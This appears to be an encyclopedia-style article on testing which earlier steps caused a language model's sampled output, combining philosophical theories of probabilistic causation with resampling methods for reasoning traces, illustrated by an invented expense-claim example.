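# Which earlier event caused a sampled output? Counterfactual dependence and resampling tests in stochastic systems

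## Rerunning a model from the same point

A language model produces its output piece by piece, usually picking each piece partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. When an answer has consequences, such as a refused refund or a rejected expense claim, someone will want to know what caused it. The obvious candidates are earlier events in the same text, such as an instruction in the prompt or a sentence of the model's own reasoning. Causal attribution for sampled outputs is the study of how to test these candidates. It draws on an older literature in philosophy and statistics about causes that make their effects more likely without guaranteeing them, and on recent experiments in which researchers restart a model partway through its own text and count how often each answer follows.

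Many of those experiments concern *reasoning traces*, the text a model writes before its answer. A trace can be split into steps, usually sentences, and any step is a candidate cause.

### How a model samples its text

The pieces are *tokens*: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. To get the next one, a neural network takes in the whole text so far and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If zᵢ is the score of token i, then

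pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the *temperature*, a number that the operator sets. A sampler draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the computation starts over on a text one token longer.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, work through a toy case. A customer-support agent has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probabilities at three temperatures are:

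| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The scores and their ranking are the same in every column. Temperature changes only how spread out the probabilities are, so a denial has a 0.1% chance at a temperature of 0.5 and about an 8% chance at 2.0. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so software usually picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling.

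To draw a token, the computer lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, generates a number in that range, and takes the token whose stretch contains the number. At temperature 1.0, "look up the order" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.637, and "escalate the case" covers 0.637 to 0.839. A draw of 0.60 therefore selects "look up the order", while a draw of 0.70 selects "escalate the case". The two runs then continue from different texts, so every later probability may differ too.

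In ordinary sampling, all the deliberate randomness comes from the lookup that picks each token. The network's own computation is a long series of multiplications and additions, and Hydari and Iqbal warn against picturing it as a machine that wanders at random among possible lines of reasoning. Two reasoning traces for the same problem can diverge simply because the sampler drew different tokens.

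### Restarting, and the problem it seems to escape

Current models are stateless, as *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) puts it, meaning that they keep no memory from one token to the next apart from the text. Servers do store intermediate results to save time, but they could recompute all of them from the text. So the text up to a chosen point and the network's *weights*, the learned numbers that define it, together fix the probabilities of whatever comes next, and only the random draws can differ between reruns from that point.

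The prompt plus the text up to the chosen point is a *prefix*. Anyone with the prefix and the weights can restore the model to exactly that point and let it continue. One complete continuation is a *rollout*, and drawing many rollouts from the same prefix is *resampling*. Bogdan and Macar, who study reasoning traces this way, observe that a prefix defines a distribution over continuations, and that the original trace is one sample from it. A researcher can also first have the model replace a sentence in the prefix, then compare how often each answer follows the original and edited prefixes. Several measures of a step's importance use this comparison.

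A human decision cannot be rerun from the same point. A clerk who turned down an expense claim on Tuesday cannot go back to the moment before she noticed the missing receipt, and if she is asked again on Wednesday, she will remember Tuesday's decision.

Statisticians have a name for her predicament. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, considers a unit u (a person, a plot of land, a piece of equipment) that could receive either a treatment t or a control c. Write Y(u, t) for the response that the unit would show under the treatment and Y(u, c) for its response under the control. The causal effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference

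Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

and the *fundamental problem of causal inference* is that nobody can observe both terms. In one of Holland's examples the unit is a fourth grader, the treatment a new year-long arithmetic programme, and the response a test score at the end of the year. The child goes through the year once, under one programme, and the other score stays unknown.

Holland describes two ways around the problem, which he calls scientific and statistical. The scientific approach assumes that a unit responds the same way over time (temporal stability) and that the first trial doesn't affect the second (causal transience). Someone who flicks a light switch off and on to see what it does makes both assumptions. If they hold, two trials in sequence show the outcomes with and without the treatment. The statistical approach is to expose some units to the treatment and others to the control, preferably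 at random, and estimate the average effect over the whole population instead of the effect on a single unit.

A language model seems easy to rerun from the same state. Holland stresses that assumptions of sameness are untestable for most units, but an engineer can compare two copies of a model's weights byte by byte, and running the model does not alter them. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) gives the example of someone who asks a model for its favourite colour and then wonders what it would have replied to a question about food. The person can't change what they asked on that occasion, but they can ask the other question now. Beckers notes that at temperature zero everyone accepts the new reply as the answer to the counterfactual question, because the model is then at least approximately a function from prompts to outputs.

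Above zero, agreement ends. Restarting from a prefix restores the situation, but the outcome is up for grabs again: two rollouts from the very same prefix may end differently although nobody changed anything. How much of the fundamental problem survives depends on what counts as the unit. Suppose it is the prefix, and the response is the probability of a given answer. Then both terms of the difference are open to estimation, as precisely as one has patience for, and the problem has gone. Now suppose that the unit is one particular run, with the draws that actually took place in it. Fresh rollouts are then different units, and resampling is an instance of the statistical solution, with its known weakness. Where effects vary widely between units, Holland writes, the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it", to the one unit that somebody cares about. (A computer's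 random numbers come from a deterministic algorithm, so a researcher could also rerun the model with the same ones; whether that recovers the missing outcome is a dispute of its own.)

### What a true rerun must hold equal

All of this assumes that the second run starts from the same point as the first. The weights must be the same, which is easy to ensure on one's own machine but harder through a commercial service, because, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, providers may put a new version behind an old model name without telling anyone. The sampling settings must also match, including the temperature and any rule that excludes unlikely tokens before the draw. These settings affect the output so directly that Beckers treats one network under two settings as effectively two models.

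The prefix has to be the full text that the network received, including hidden instructions, retrieved documents and descriptions of available tools. For an agent, a model that takes actions and receives results, the environment has to match too. If the first run queried a database that has since changed, a new answer may differ because of that change rather than the step under test. Hydari and Iqbal recommend using recorded tool results, snapshots or simulated environments. Recorded results are not always enough, because a rollout can make a query that the original run never made.

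The last condition is easy to overlook. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers affects the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines post by Horace He and colleagues, gives an example in standard floating-point arithmetic. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Language model servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of additions inside the network. A request's scores therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

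The effect appears even at temperature zero, where repeated runs should give the same output. He and colleagues gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different completions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the team replaced the low-level routines with versions whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, an improved version of the new routines took 42 seconds for a job that otherwise took 26.

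Reasoning traces are especially exposed to rounding differences because they are long. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, a rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of thought, and batch size, GPU count and GPU version all matter. The issue persists at positive temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats it as a shift in the token probabilities, which may affect sampled output too.

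Such shifts can ruin an exact replay of one run, but they probably matter little for resampling, because the sampler's own randomness is much larger. With 100 rollouts from a prefix where an answer has an even chance, sampling alone gives the estimated rate a standard error of about five percentage points. It is still sensible to interleave the runs with and without the step on the same servers, so that a busy hour doesn't affect only one group.

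### One rejection, or rejections in general

Even with a perfect rerun, we still have to decide what the count of rollouts is evidence for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) opens with two claims, "The drought caused the famine" and "Drowsy driving causes crashes." Philosophers call the first, about one drought and one famine, a claim of token causation, and the second, about drowsy driving in general, a claim of type causation. "Token" here doesn't mean a piece of text. Token causation is also called *actual causation*, and an *actual cause* is an event that caused a particular effect on a particular occasion. Ellery Eells makes the same distinction in *Token-level probabilistic causation*, a chapter of his book *Probabilistic Causality*, where token causation holds between two events that both occurred and type causation holds between properties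 or factors.

Philosophers disagree about how type and token causal claims are related. On one prominent view they describe separate relations, while others hold that a type claim generalises over many token claims. Either way, a type claim doesn't establish what caused a particular event. In *Causal Factors, Inference and Explanation*, Elliott Sober imagines a smoker who has had a heart attack. Smoking may well have raised the man's risk, but something else may have caused this heart attack.

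Resampling falls between the two. Each rollout starts from one exact prefix, with every earlier word in place, so the test is more specific than one about a broad type such as "sentences about missing receipts". But the result is a rate over many continuations, and only one continuation is the run to be explained.

### An expense claim

In an invented example, a company uses a language model to judge expense claims. In one run, the model restates the claim in step 1, notes that a receipt is missing in step 2, and writes "so I should reject it" in step 3. It then outputs "reject".

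Suppose that someone has resampled the model so many times, from each point in this trace, that the chance of "reject" is known exactly:

| Where the rollouts start | Chance of "reject" |
|---|---|
| After the prompt, before step 1 | 0.52 |
| After step 1 | 0.52 |
| After step 2, the missing receipt | 0.60 |
| After a step of different meaning in the place of step 2 | 0.50 |
| After step 3, "so I should reject it" | 0.98 |

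When the model continues from the end of step 1, it writes step 2 or a sentence with the same meaning 20% of the time, and something with a different meaning the other 80%. These rates are consistent with the 52% chance of rejection just before step 2, since 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.52.

Someone whose claim the company has rejected might ask whether the model would still have rejected it without the remark about the receipt. The reruns can't give a yes or no answer, only the rate at which the model rejects the claim without the remark, which is half the time. They also show that restating the claim didn't change the chance of rejection, and that rejection was nearly certain by the end of step 3. All three steps occurred and the model rejected the claim, so which of these steps caused the rejection?

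## Causes as events that raise the probability of their effects

One way to answer is to ask, for each step, whether the model would still have rejected the claim without it. This is the but-for test, and it checks for *counterfactual dependence*. An effect counterfactually depends on an earlier event if it would not have occurred without that event. Collins, Hall and Paul illustrate this in *Counterfactuals and Causation* with a glass that shatters when someone strikes it. The blow caused the shattering because the glass would otherwise have stayed whole. To decide what would have happened without the blow, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis proposed looking at the closest *possible world* in which nobody strikes the glass. A possible world is a way things could have gone, and the closest one differs as little as possible from what actually happened.

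The test fails when the outcome is a matter of chance. Collins and colleagues point out that it seems wrong to say an untossed fair coin would land heads if someone tossed it, even if it later does land heads. The worlds where it lands tails are just as close. Likewise, if we remove the remark about the receipt from the expense trace, the model rejects the claim in some of the closest worlds and not in others. Read strictly, the test then shows no dependence on step 2, or on any other step whose removal leaves some chance of rejection.

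Lewis thought this unacceptable. In *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), he notes that many people believe most events had some chance of not happening, yet still make ordinary causal claims. He imagines someone who connects a bomb to a randomizer driven by a radioactive source. If the bomb goes off, connecting it caused the explosion, however low the randomizer was set. A cause therefore has to make its effect more likely than it would otherwise have been, though the effect may still be unlikely. The accounts below differ over how to make that comparison.

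### Comparing conditional probabilities

The simplest comparison uses conditional probabilities. C is a candidate cause of E if

P(E | C) > P(E | not C)

where P(E | C), the probability of E given C, is P(E and C) divided by P(C). Christopher Hitchcock, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), which he revised in 2018, credits Hans Reichenbach with the first fully developed theory along these lines, in a book of 1956. Patrick Suppes reached an equivalent definition independently in 1970.

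Some authors compare P(E | C) with the overall probability P(E) instead. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, a survey of causal methods for checking software, show that the two inequalities always hold or fail together. Writing p for P(C),

P(E | C) − P(E) = (1 − p) × [P(E | C) − P(E | not C)]

For step 2, counting from the end of step 1, p is 0.20 and the equation is 0.08 = 0.80 × 0.10. The 0.08 is smaller than the 0.10 because the overall rate already includes the runs in which C occurs. If the model almost always wrote a step, the difference from the overall rate would be close to zero even if the step mattered a lot.

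As a definition of cause, the inequality lets in far too much. The standard example is a barometer. A drop in air pressure makes the mercury fall and also brings storms. Here are invented figures for 1,000 days:

| | Days | Days with a storm |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure drops, mercury falls | 180 | 144 |
| Pressure drops, mercury does not fall | 20 | 16 |
| Pressure steady, mercury falls | 80 | 4 |
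| Pressure steady, mercury does not fall | 720 | 36 |

Storms occur on 148 of the 260 days when the mercury falls (57%) and on 52 of the other 740 (7%), so falling mercury counts as a cause of storms under this definition. Storms also count as a cause of falling mercury, because the mercury falls on 74% of stormy days and 14% of the rest. Whenever one event raises the probability of another, the second also raises the probability of the first.

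Reichenbach and Suppes restore the direction by requiring the cause to come before the effect. That rules out the storm as a cause of the mercury's fall, but not the reverse, because the mercury falls first. They therefore add a condition about common causes. An event B *screens off* C from E if, once B is given, C makes no further difference to E:

P(E | B and C) = P(E | B)

On days when the pressure drops, the chance of a storm is 80% whether the mercury falls (144 of 180 days) or not (16 of 20). The drop in pressure therefore screens the mercury off from the storm. C is a cause of E only if no earlier or simultaneous event screens C off from E in this way.

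The restriction on timing keeps indirect causes from being ruled out. Suppose that after step 3, "so I should reject it", rejection is equally likely whatever reasoning came before. Step 3 would then screen off the remark about the missing receipt from the rejection, but only because it comes between them. The remark could still cause the rejection through step 3.

### Holding the background fixed

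Common causes can also hide a real effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines that country people smoke much more than city people, while city pollution causes more lung cancer than smoking does. With invented numbers for 2,000 people, the cancer cases might be:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 40 of 800 (5%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| City | 40 of 200 (20%) | 96 of 800 (12%) |
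| Together | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Smoking could raise the rate of cancer in both the country and the city, yet smokers could have a lower rate overall if most of them lived in the country, where the air is cleaner, and most nonsmokers lived in the city. Nancy Cartwright (1979) and Brian Skyrms (1980) pointed out that this kind of reversal, known as *Simpson's paradox*, is a problem for probabilistic theories of causation. The basic inequality requires a cause to raise the overall probability of its effect, but some causes don't, so satisfying it is not necessary for causation. It is not sufficient either.

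Cartwright's remedy was to require that C raise the probability of E in every *background context*. A context fixes all the other causes of E as present or absent, except those that C brings about. To test whether smoking causes cancer, we should hold fixed where people live, but not whether they have tar in their lungs, because smoking may cause cancer through the tar. But to know what to hold fixed, we must already know what else causes E, so the definition no longer explains causation in terms of probability alone.

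Cartwright set a strong requirement, that a cause raise the probability of its effect in every background context. John Dupré imagined a rare gene that makes smoking protect its carriers against lung cancer. By Cartwright's standard, smoking would then not cause lung cancer, although few people would withdraw the claim that it does on hearing about the gene. Skyrms proposed a weaker condition, that a cause raise the probability in at least one context and lower it in none, but smoking would fail this too because it lowers the probability among carriers. Ellery Eells kept the requirement that contexts agree, but made causal claims relative to a population. On his account, smoking would be a mixed cause in the population as a whole, a positive cause among people without the gene and a negative cause among carriers.

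Dupré preferred to average over contexts, weighting each by how common it is. In the smoking table, where half the people live in each place, the averages are 12.5% with smoking and 7% without, which undoes the reversal. A randomized trial is designed to make the same comparison. The encyclopedia treats the dispute between Eells and Dupré as one about how to use the word "cause", since both can agree about which factors matter in which contexts.

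Anyone who studied the expense model by collecting its past traces would face the same problems. Large claims might prompt both more remarks about receipts and more rejections, just as low pressure brings both falling mercury and storms. Restarting the model from one prefix removes this kind of confounding, because the claim, the company's policy and all the reasoning so far are the same in every rollout. But the result then holds only for that one background context. Across all the company's claims, the remark could still be a mixed cause in Eells's sense, for instance if the policy doesn't require receipts for taxi fares.

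### Lewis's comparison of chances

The theories so far are mainly about kinds of event. Lewis used counterfactuals about chance to analyze causation between particular events. Suppose that c and e both occur. Then e *causally depends* on c if, had c not occurred, the chance of e immediately after the time of c would have been very much less than it actually was.

These chances belong to the single case and are not frequencies across similar cases, although frequencies can be evidence for them. Lewis disliked single-case chances but saw no way to make sense of some established scientific theories without them. They are easier to accept for a language model, since each continuation of a prefix has a definite probability whether or not anyone samples it.

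Lewis's version avoids counting the barometer's fall as a cause of the storm, and it needs no list of background factors to do so. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that ordinary counterfactuals do not "backtrack" from effects to causes. If the mercury had not fallen, the pressure would still have dropped, and a storm would have been as likely as before. Lewis gets this result from the way he chooses the closest world. Its history matches ours until shortly before c, when a small violation of the laws of nature prevents c, and from then on the laws operate as usual. An experimenter who replaces one sentence in a prefix and restarts the model does something very similar. The earlier text stays the same, the edit corresponds to the small violation, and the model then runs as usual.

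Lewis may not have been entitled to rule out backtracking. Collins and colleagues report an argument by Adam Elga (2000) that, because of how entropy behaves in our world, an equally small miracle could join a different past to the actual future. If so, Lewis's standard of closeness does not favour keeping the past fixed. The objection matters little for reruns of a model, because the experimenter keeps the earlier text fixed.

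Lewis also had a technical reason to avoid conditional probabilities. If c was certain to happen, P(not c) is zero and P(e | not c) would require division by zero. He thought an adequate analysis should work the same way whether or not the world is deterministic. For example, if the expense model writes the remark about the receipt at temperature zero, it does so every time, so there are no sampled runs without the remark to count. A researcher can still replace the remark with another sentence and see what the model does.

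The definition's "very much less" is vague. Lewis means less by a large factor, not by a large difference, but he gives no minimum factor. A fall from 1% to 0.1% counts the same as a fall from 100% to 10%, so setting up a bomb with a tiny chance of exploding can qualify as a cause. Measuring by factors is awkward for outcomes that were fairly likely anyway. If an effect would have had a 50% chance without c, then c can at most double that chance, so even an event that made the effect certain might not meet the standard.

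Lewis also does not assume that e would have had one exact chance without c. The chance might have taken any of several values, as long as all of them are much lower than x. Many different sentences could replace step 2, and the comparison may depend on which one we choose.

On Lewis's account, c causes e if a chain of events leads from c to e and each event in the chain causally depends on the one before, even if e does not depend directly on c. A cause must therefore raise the chance of the next event in the chain, but it need not raise the chance of the final effect and can even lower it. Lewis adds that a chance event can have causes, but nothing causes it to happen *rather than not*. If he is right, we can ask what caused the rejection, but there is no causal explanation of why the model rejected the claim instead of approving it when both were possible.

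### Is there a fact about what would have happened?

Some philosophers think that Lewis gives up on the but-for test too early. Suppose that an effect had an 88% chance with c and would have had a 3% chance without it. The objector in Lewis's postscript reasons that there is a 97% probability that the effect would not have happened without c, in which case c was a cause, and a 3% probability that it would have happened anyway, in which case c was not. We can't tell which is true. On this view, there is a definite fact about whether the expense claim would have failed without the remark, and the 50% rate reflects our ignorance of it.

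Lewis replies that such a fact would have to be a further feature of the world, over and above its history, laws and chances, and he calls this "a metaphysical burden quite out of proportion to its intuitive appeal". Earlier history, the laws of nature and the chances can't supply the fact, because the example stipulates that they leave the effect with a chance and not a certainty. Later history does contain the outcome, but it normally can't be carried over into the counterfactual situation, because many plainly false counterfactuals would then come out true.

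The objection is still appealing. Collins and colleagues recall Sidney Morgenbesser's example of a person who declines a bet on a coin toss and, after the coin lands, hears that they would have won. That remark seems to imply that the coin would have landed the same way if the person had bet. Lewis suspects that his opponents are half thinking of *counterfeit chance*, where details too small for anyone to discover have already settled the outcome. He grants the objection in that case, because those details are ordinary hidden facts that would still have been there without c. His reply therefore covers only genuine chance, and a sampler whose random numbers come from a deterministic algorithm looks more like the counterfeit kind.

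### Probability-raising causes in a Markov chain

Computer scientists who check the behaviour of software have defined probability raising exactly. They often model a system as a *Markov chain*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another, where the next move depends only on the current state. A language model's text forms such a chain if each state is all the text the network can take in at once, its *context window*. Single tokens can't serve as the states, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, because what follows the word "receipt" also depends on the words before it. Generating text simulates the chain, starting from the prompt. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) proves that the Markov property holds when the states are token sequences up to a fixed length.

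As long as the text fits in the window, the current state is the prefix. Each possible next token leads to a different, longer prefix, and a finished text is a terminal state.

The model has no memory apart from the text, so a prefix containing step 2 is equally likely to lead to "reject" whether the model wrote that exact sentence or a researcher pasted it in. For a given wording, then, the conditional probability equals the probability after an intervention. The two differ for the barometer, because pushing the mercury down by hand would not bring on a storm.

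Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek (2022), in *Foundations of Probability-Raising Causality in Markov Decision Processes*, define causes for a wider class of systems in which someone may also choose actions. In a plain Markov chain there are no choices, and the definitions become simpler. The effect is a set of terminal states, such as all finished texts that end in "reject", and a cause is a set of earlier states. It can qualify in two ways:

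- It is a *strict* probability-raising cause if, for every state c in the set, P(effect | the chain reaches c before any other state in the set) > P(effect).
- It is a *global* probability-raising cause if P(effect | the chain reaches some state in the set) > P(effect).

Every strict cause is also a global cause, because an average of numbers that all exceed P(effect) must exceed it too. But a global cause need not be strict. In an example from the paper, a chain reaches states c₁ and c₂ with probability 1/3 each. The effect is certain after c₁, has probability 1/4 after c₂, and has probability 1/2 overall. Given that the chain reaches one of the two states, the effect has probability 5/8, so together they form a global cause. They do not form a strict cause, because reaching c₂ lowers the effect's probability from 1/2 to 1/4.

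The difference between global and strict causes matters when we treat sentences with the same meaning as one step. Suppose the expense model has three equally common ways to mention the missing receipt, followed by rejection 70%, 60% and 50% of the time. The average is 60%, above the 52% that applies before step 2, so mentioning the missing receipt is a global cause of rejection. It is not a strict cause, because the third wording lowers the chance of rejection from 52% to 50%. The global form may be enough for someone who wants to know whether the receipt matters, but a company deciding which sentences should trigger an alert needs the strict one.

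The starting state can never be a cause under these definitions, because P(effect) is already conditioned on it. If the chain starts from the prompt, nothing in the prompt can count as a cause, however strongly it influenced the output. Testing whether an instruction in the prompt caused the output requires a larger model in which the prompt could have been different.

The choice of starting point also affects later steps, since a state contains everything written so far. Suppose that after the remark about the receipt, the model had added that the employee is usually reliable, which lowered the chance of rejection from 60% to 55%. Measured from the prompt, where the chance was 52%, the new prefix would still be a probability-raising cause of rejection. The sentence about reliability would then be credited with an increase due to the sentence before it. A test of a single step therefore has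 to start the chain just before that step.

Baier, Funke and colleagues describe causes of this type as forward-looking. They are suited to predicting what a system will do, which is a different task from explaining a run that has already ended. One version in the survey, meant for alarms, picks out a set of run prefixes. After each prefix, the probability of an error is at least a chosen threshold, and almost every run that ends in the error begins with one of these prefixes.

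### The missing receipt and the decision to reject

Under the conditional-probability account, both steps are causes. After step 1, the chance of rejection is 0.60 with the remark about the receipt and 0.50 without it. The text before the remark is the same in both cases, so an earlier common cause cannot explain the difference.

The table gives the probability of rejection as 0.60 just before step 3 and 0.98 just after it, but doesn't give the probability without step 3. That probability must be below 0.60, because 0.60 is an average over rollouts with and without a sentence like step 3, and the rollouts with one are above 0.60. Step 3 therefore raises the probability of rejection, however often the model writes such a sentence.

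Lewis's account is harder to apply. The remark about the receipt makes rejection only 1.2 times as likely as it would be without it. That is hardly "very much less", and the rejection does not directly depend on step 2. Whether it depends on step 3 varies with how often the model writes that step after step 2:

| How often the model writes step 3 | Chance of rejection without it | Factor by which step 3 raises the chance |
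|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 50% of the time | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 60% of the time | 0.03 | 33 |

In the bottom row, the model almost never rejects a claim without first writing something like "so I should reject it", so the rejection clearly depends on that sentence. In the top row, the model usually rejects claims even without such a sentence, so the sentence makes much less difference. Lewis gives no cut-off for deciding the middle row.

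If the rejection depends on step 3, and step 3 depends on the remark about the receipt, the remark could still be a cause of the rejection through this chain. Whether step 3 depends on the remark varies with how we describe the step. If step 3 is any sentence announcing a rejection, the model would probably write one nearly as often without the remark, since it rejects the claim half the time anyway. Step 3 would then not depend on the remark, and there would be no chain. If step 3 is instead the conclusion that the missing receipt is grounds for rejection, the model would rarely write it without first noting that the receipt was missing. Then the chain may hold, and the remark would be a cause of the rejection even though it raised the chance of rejection by only ten percentage points.

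## Measuring a step's effect by resampling from just before it

The verdicts on the missing receipt rested on exact chances of rejection, which an invented example can simply supply. For a real trace, researchers have to estimate those chances from rollouts. To test step i, they can:

1. cut the trace just before step i and draw a batch of rollouts, letting the model write a new step i each time and carry on to an answer;
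2. cut the trace just after the original step i and draw a second batch;
3. compare how often each answer occurs in the two batches.

To test step 2 of the expense trace, a researcher starts the first batch at the end of step 1 and the second at the end of step 2. The second batch can also serve as the first batch for step 3, so the researcher needs only one batch for each gap between steps.

Every rollout also needs enough tokens to finish. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut traces at successive points and let the reasoning continue for up to 1,024 more tokens. One model's traces seemed to contain breakthroughs, after which it usually found the answer. But when Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from prefixes of only 16 tokens. The supposed breakthroughs were the points where the remaining reasoning became short enough to fit within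 the original limit. Across 178 problem-model pairs, Bulut found only one where a prefix kept a large advantage over fresh starts of up to 4,096 tokens.

### Three measures of importance

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compare three ways to score a sentence.

*Forced-answer importance*, the oldest of these measures, skips the rest of the reasoning. The researcher stops the model just before the sentence, appends something like "Therefore, the final answer is", and records the answer. They collect 100 answers this way, do the same just after the sentence, and compare the two sets. This method can miss the effect of a sentence that sets up a later calculation, because the model has to answer before doing the calculation.

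*Resampling importance* avoids this by letting every rollout run to the end, as in the procedure above. But the model sometimes writes the same step again, which makes the two batches more alike and reduces the measured difference. For step 2 the difference is 0.08 instead of 0.10, and it would shrink to 0.01 if the model wrote that remark 90% of the time.

*Counterfactual importance* leaves out those repeats by comparing the second batch only with rollouts whose replacement sentence differs in meaning from the original. To sort thousands of sentences automatically, Bogdan and colleagues use an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The *cosine similarity* of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original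 is below 0.8.

Each measure needs a way to express how far apart two sets of answers are, and Bogdan and colleagues use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If P(a) is the probability of answer a without the step, and Q(a) is its probability with the step, then

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) × ln[P(a) / Q(a)]

In words, take each answer, work out how many times likelier it is without the step than with it, take the logarithm, and average over the answers that the model gives without the step. The result is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. For step 2, the calculation is

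0.50 × ln(0.50 / 0.60) + 0.50 × ln(0.50 / 0.40) = −0.091 + 0.112 ≈ 0.020 nats

This number is small. Suppose someone knows both rejection rates and sees a series of decisions, all made without the remark about the receipt, but isn't told whether the remark was there. If they start with even odds, they will need about 150 decisions, on average, before the odds reach 20 to 1 that it was absent.

KL divergence is useful for maths problems, where a model may give dozens of different answers and a single number has to cover them all. It is a poor measure for a yes-or-no decision. It has no sign, so a step that lowered the chance of rejection from 0.50 to 0.40 would also score 0.020. It gives more weight to changes near certainty, so a rise from 0.88 to 0.98 scores 0.12, six times as much as the rise from 0.50 to 0.60. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) adds that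 the score can go up when probability merely moves between answers that aren't of interest, such as two wrong ones. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses the plain difference in the rate of "yes" to study a model that decides whether to interview job candidates. The plain difference is also the better choice for the expense claim, where it is 0.10.

### How many rollouts it takes

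A batch of rollouts gives only an estimate. If the two batches have n₁ and n₂ rollouts, and the true rejection rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With rates of 0.60 and 0.50 and 100 rollouts a side, this comes to 0.07. The true difference is 0.10, but about one estimate in twenty will fall outside the range from −0.04 to 0.24. A significance test at the 5% level would detect the effect of step 2 only about 30% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, each side needs

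(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 385 rollouts

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Counterfactual importance costs more, because only 80% of the replacements for step 2 differ in meaning, so 385 usable rollouts take about 480 draws. The less often the model writes something different, the worse this gets. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ.

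Noise also inflates KL divergence. Two batches rarely match exactly even when the step has no effect, and since the score can't be negative, every mismatch raises it. With two possible answers and 100 rollouts in each batch, a step with no effect scores about 0.01 nats on average, which is half the true score of step 2. If an answer appears in the first batch but not the second, the formula divides by zero, so the researcher has to adjust the counts first.

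Testing every step of a long trace also produces false alarms. Someone who tests 144 sentences at the 5% level should expect about seven even if no sentence matters. Du and colleagues used 50 rollouts per step. With that many, a single comparison can reliably detect only a difference in probability of about 0.28 or more when the outcome is about as likely as not. When they simulated traces in which nothing changed, step-by-step testing still flagged at least one step in 14–25% of them.

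To solve this, they assume that the chance of an answer stays level for a while and then jumps. All the rollouts between two jumps can then count towards the same estimate, so 25 steps with 50 rollouts each give 1,250. In simulations, this method found the right step for 73–77% of jumps of 0.2, compared with 38–42% for step-by-step testing, and it wrongly flagged a change in fewer than 4 in 10,000 traces that had none. Its main failure was attributing gradual rises to a single step, which it usually did when the chance rose steadily over ten steps.

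Some evidence supports the description in terms of levels and jumps. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) found that with hundreds of rollouts at each point, the answer rates traced smooth curves apart from a few sharp changes. Most of the jitter in smaller samples was sampling noise, which shrank with the square root of the number of rollouts, as the formula above predicts. They tested two fairly small models on multiple-choice questions, so results may differ for longer and more open-ended tasks.

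Rounding differences between server runs matter less here. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026), two identical batches of requests with the same random seeds disagreed on 9–23% of estimates at individual decision tokens. That is a serious problem for anyone relying on single samples, but it has little effect on averages over many tokens and rollouts.

### From tokens to sentences

Researchers first ran this kind of test on single tokens. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested whether changing one token could lead a text to a different answer. They had GPT-3.5 write a response, went back to each token, and listed the alternatives that had at least a 5% chance at that point. They then sampled 30 continuations from each alternative. This took about a million tokens per response, so they analysed only about 30 questions from each of seven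 tasks.

One question was about an actress born on a certain date. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model instead wrote the first name of Mia Sara. From then on, it almost always gave the wrong answer. Using a statistical model, the team found at least one such abrupt change in 63% of responses on a task about joining the last letters of names, 43% on a test of general knowledge, and none on a simple puzzle about coin flips. They also estimated the probability that the model would complete a response without drawing a token that would have sharply changed the distribution of answers. This probability averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task.

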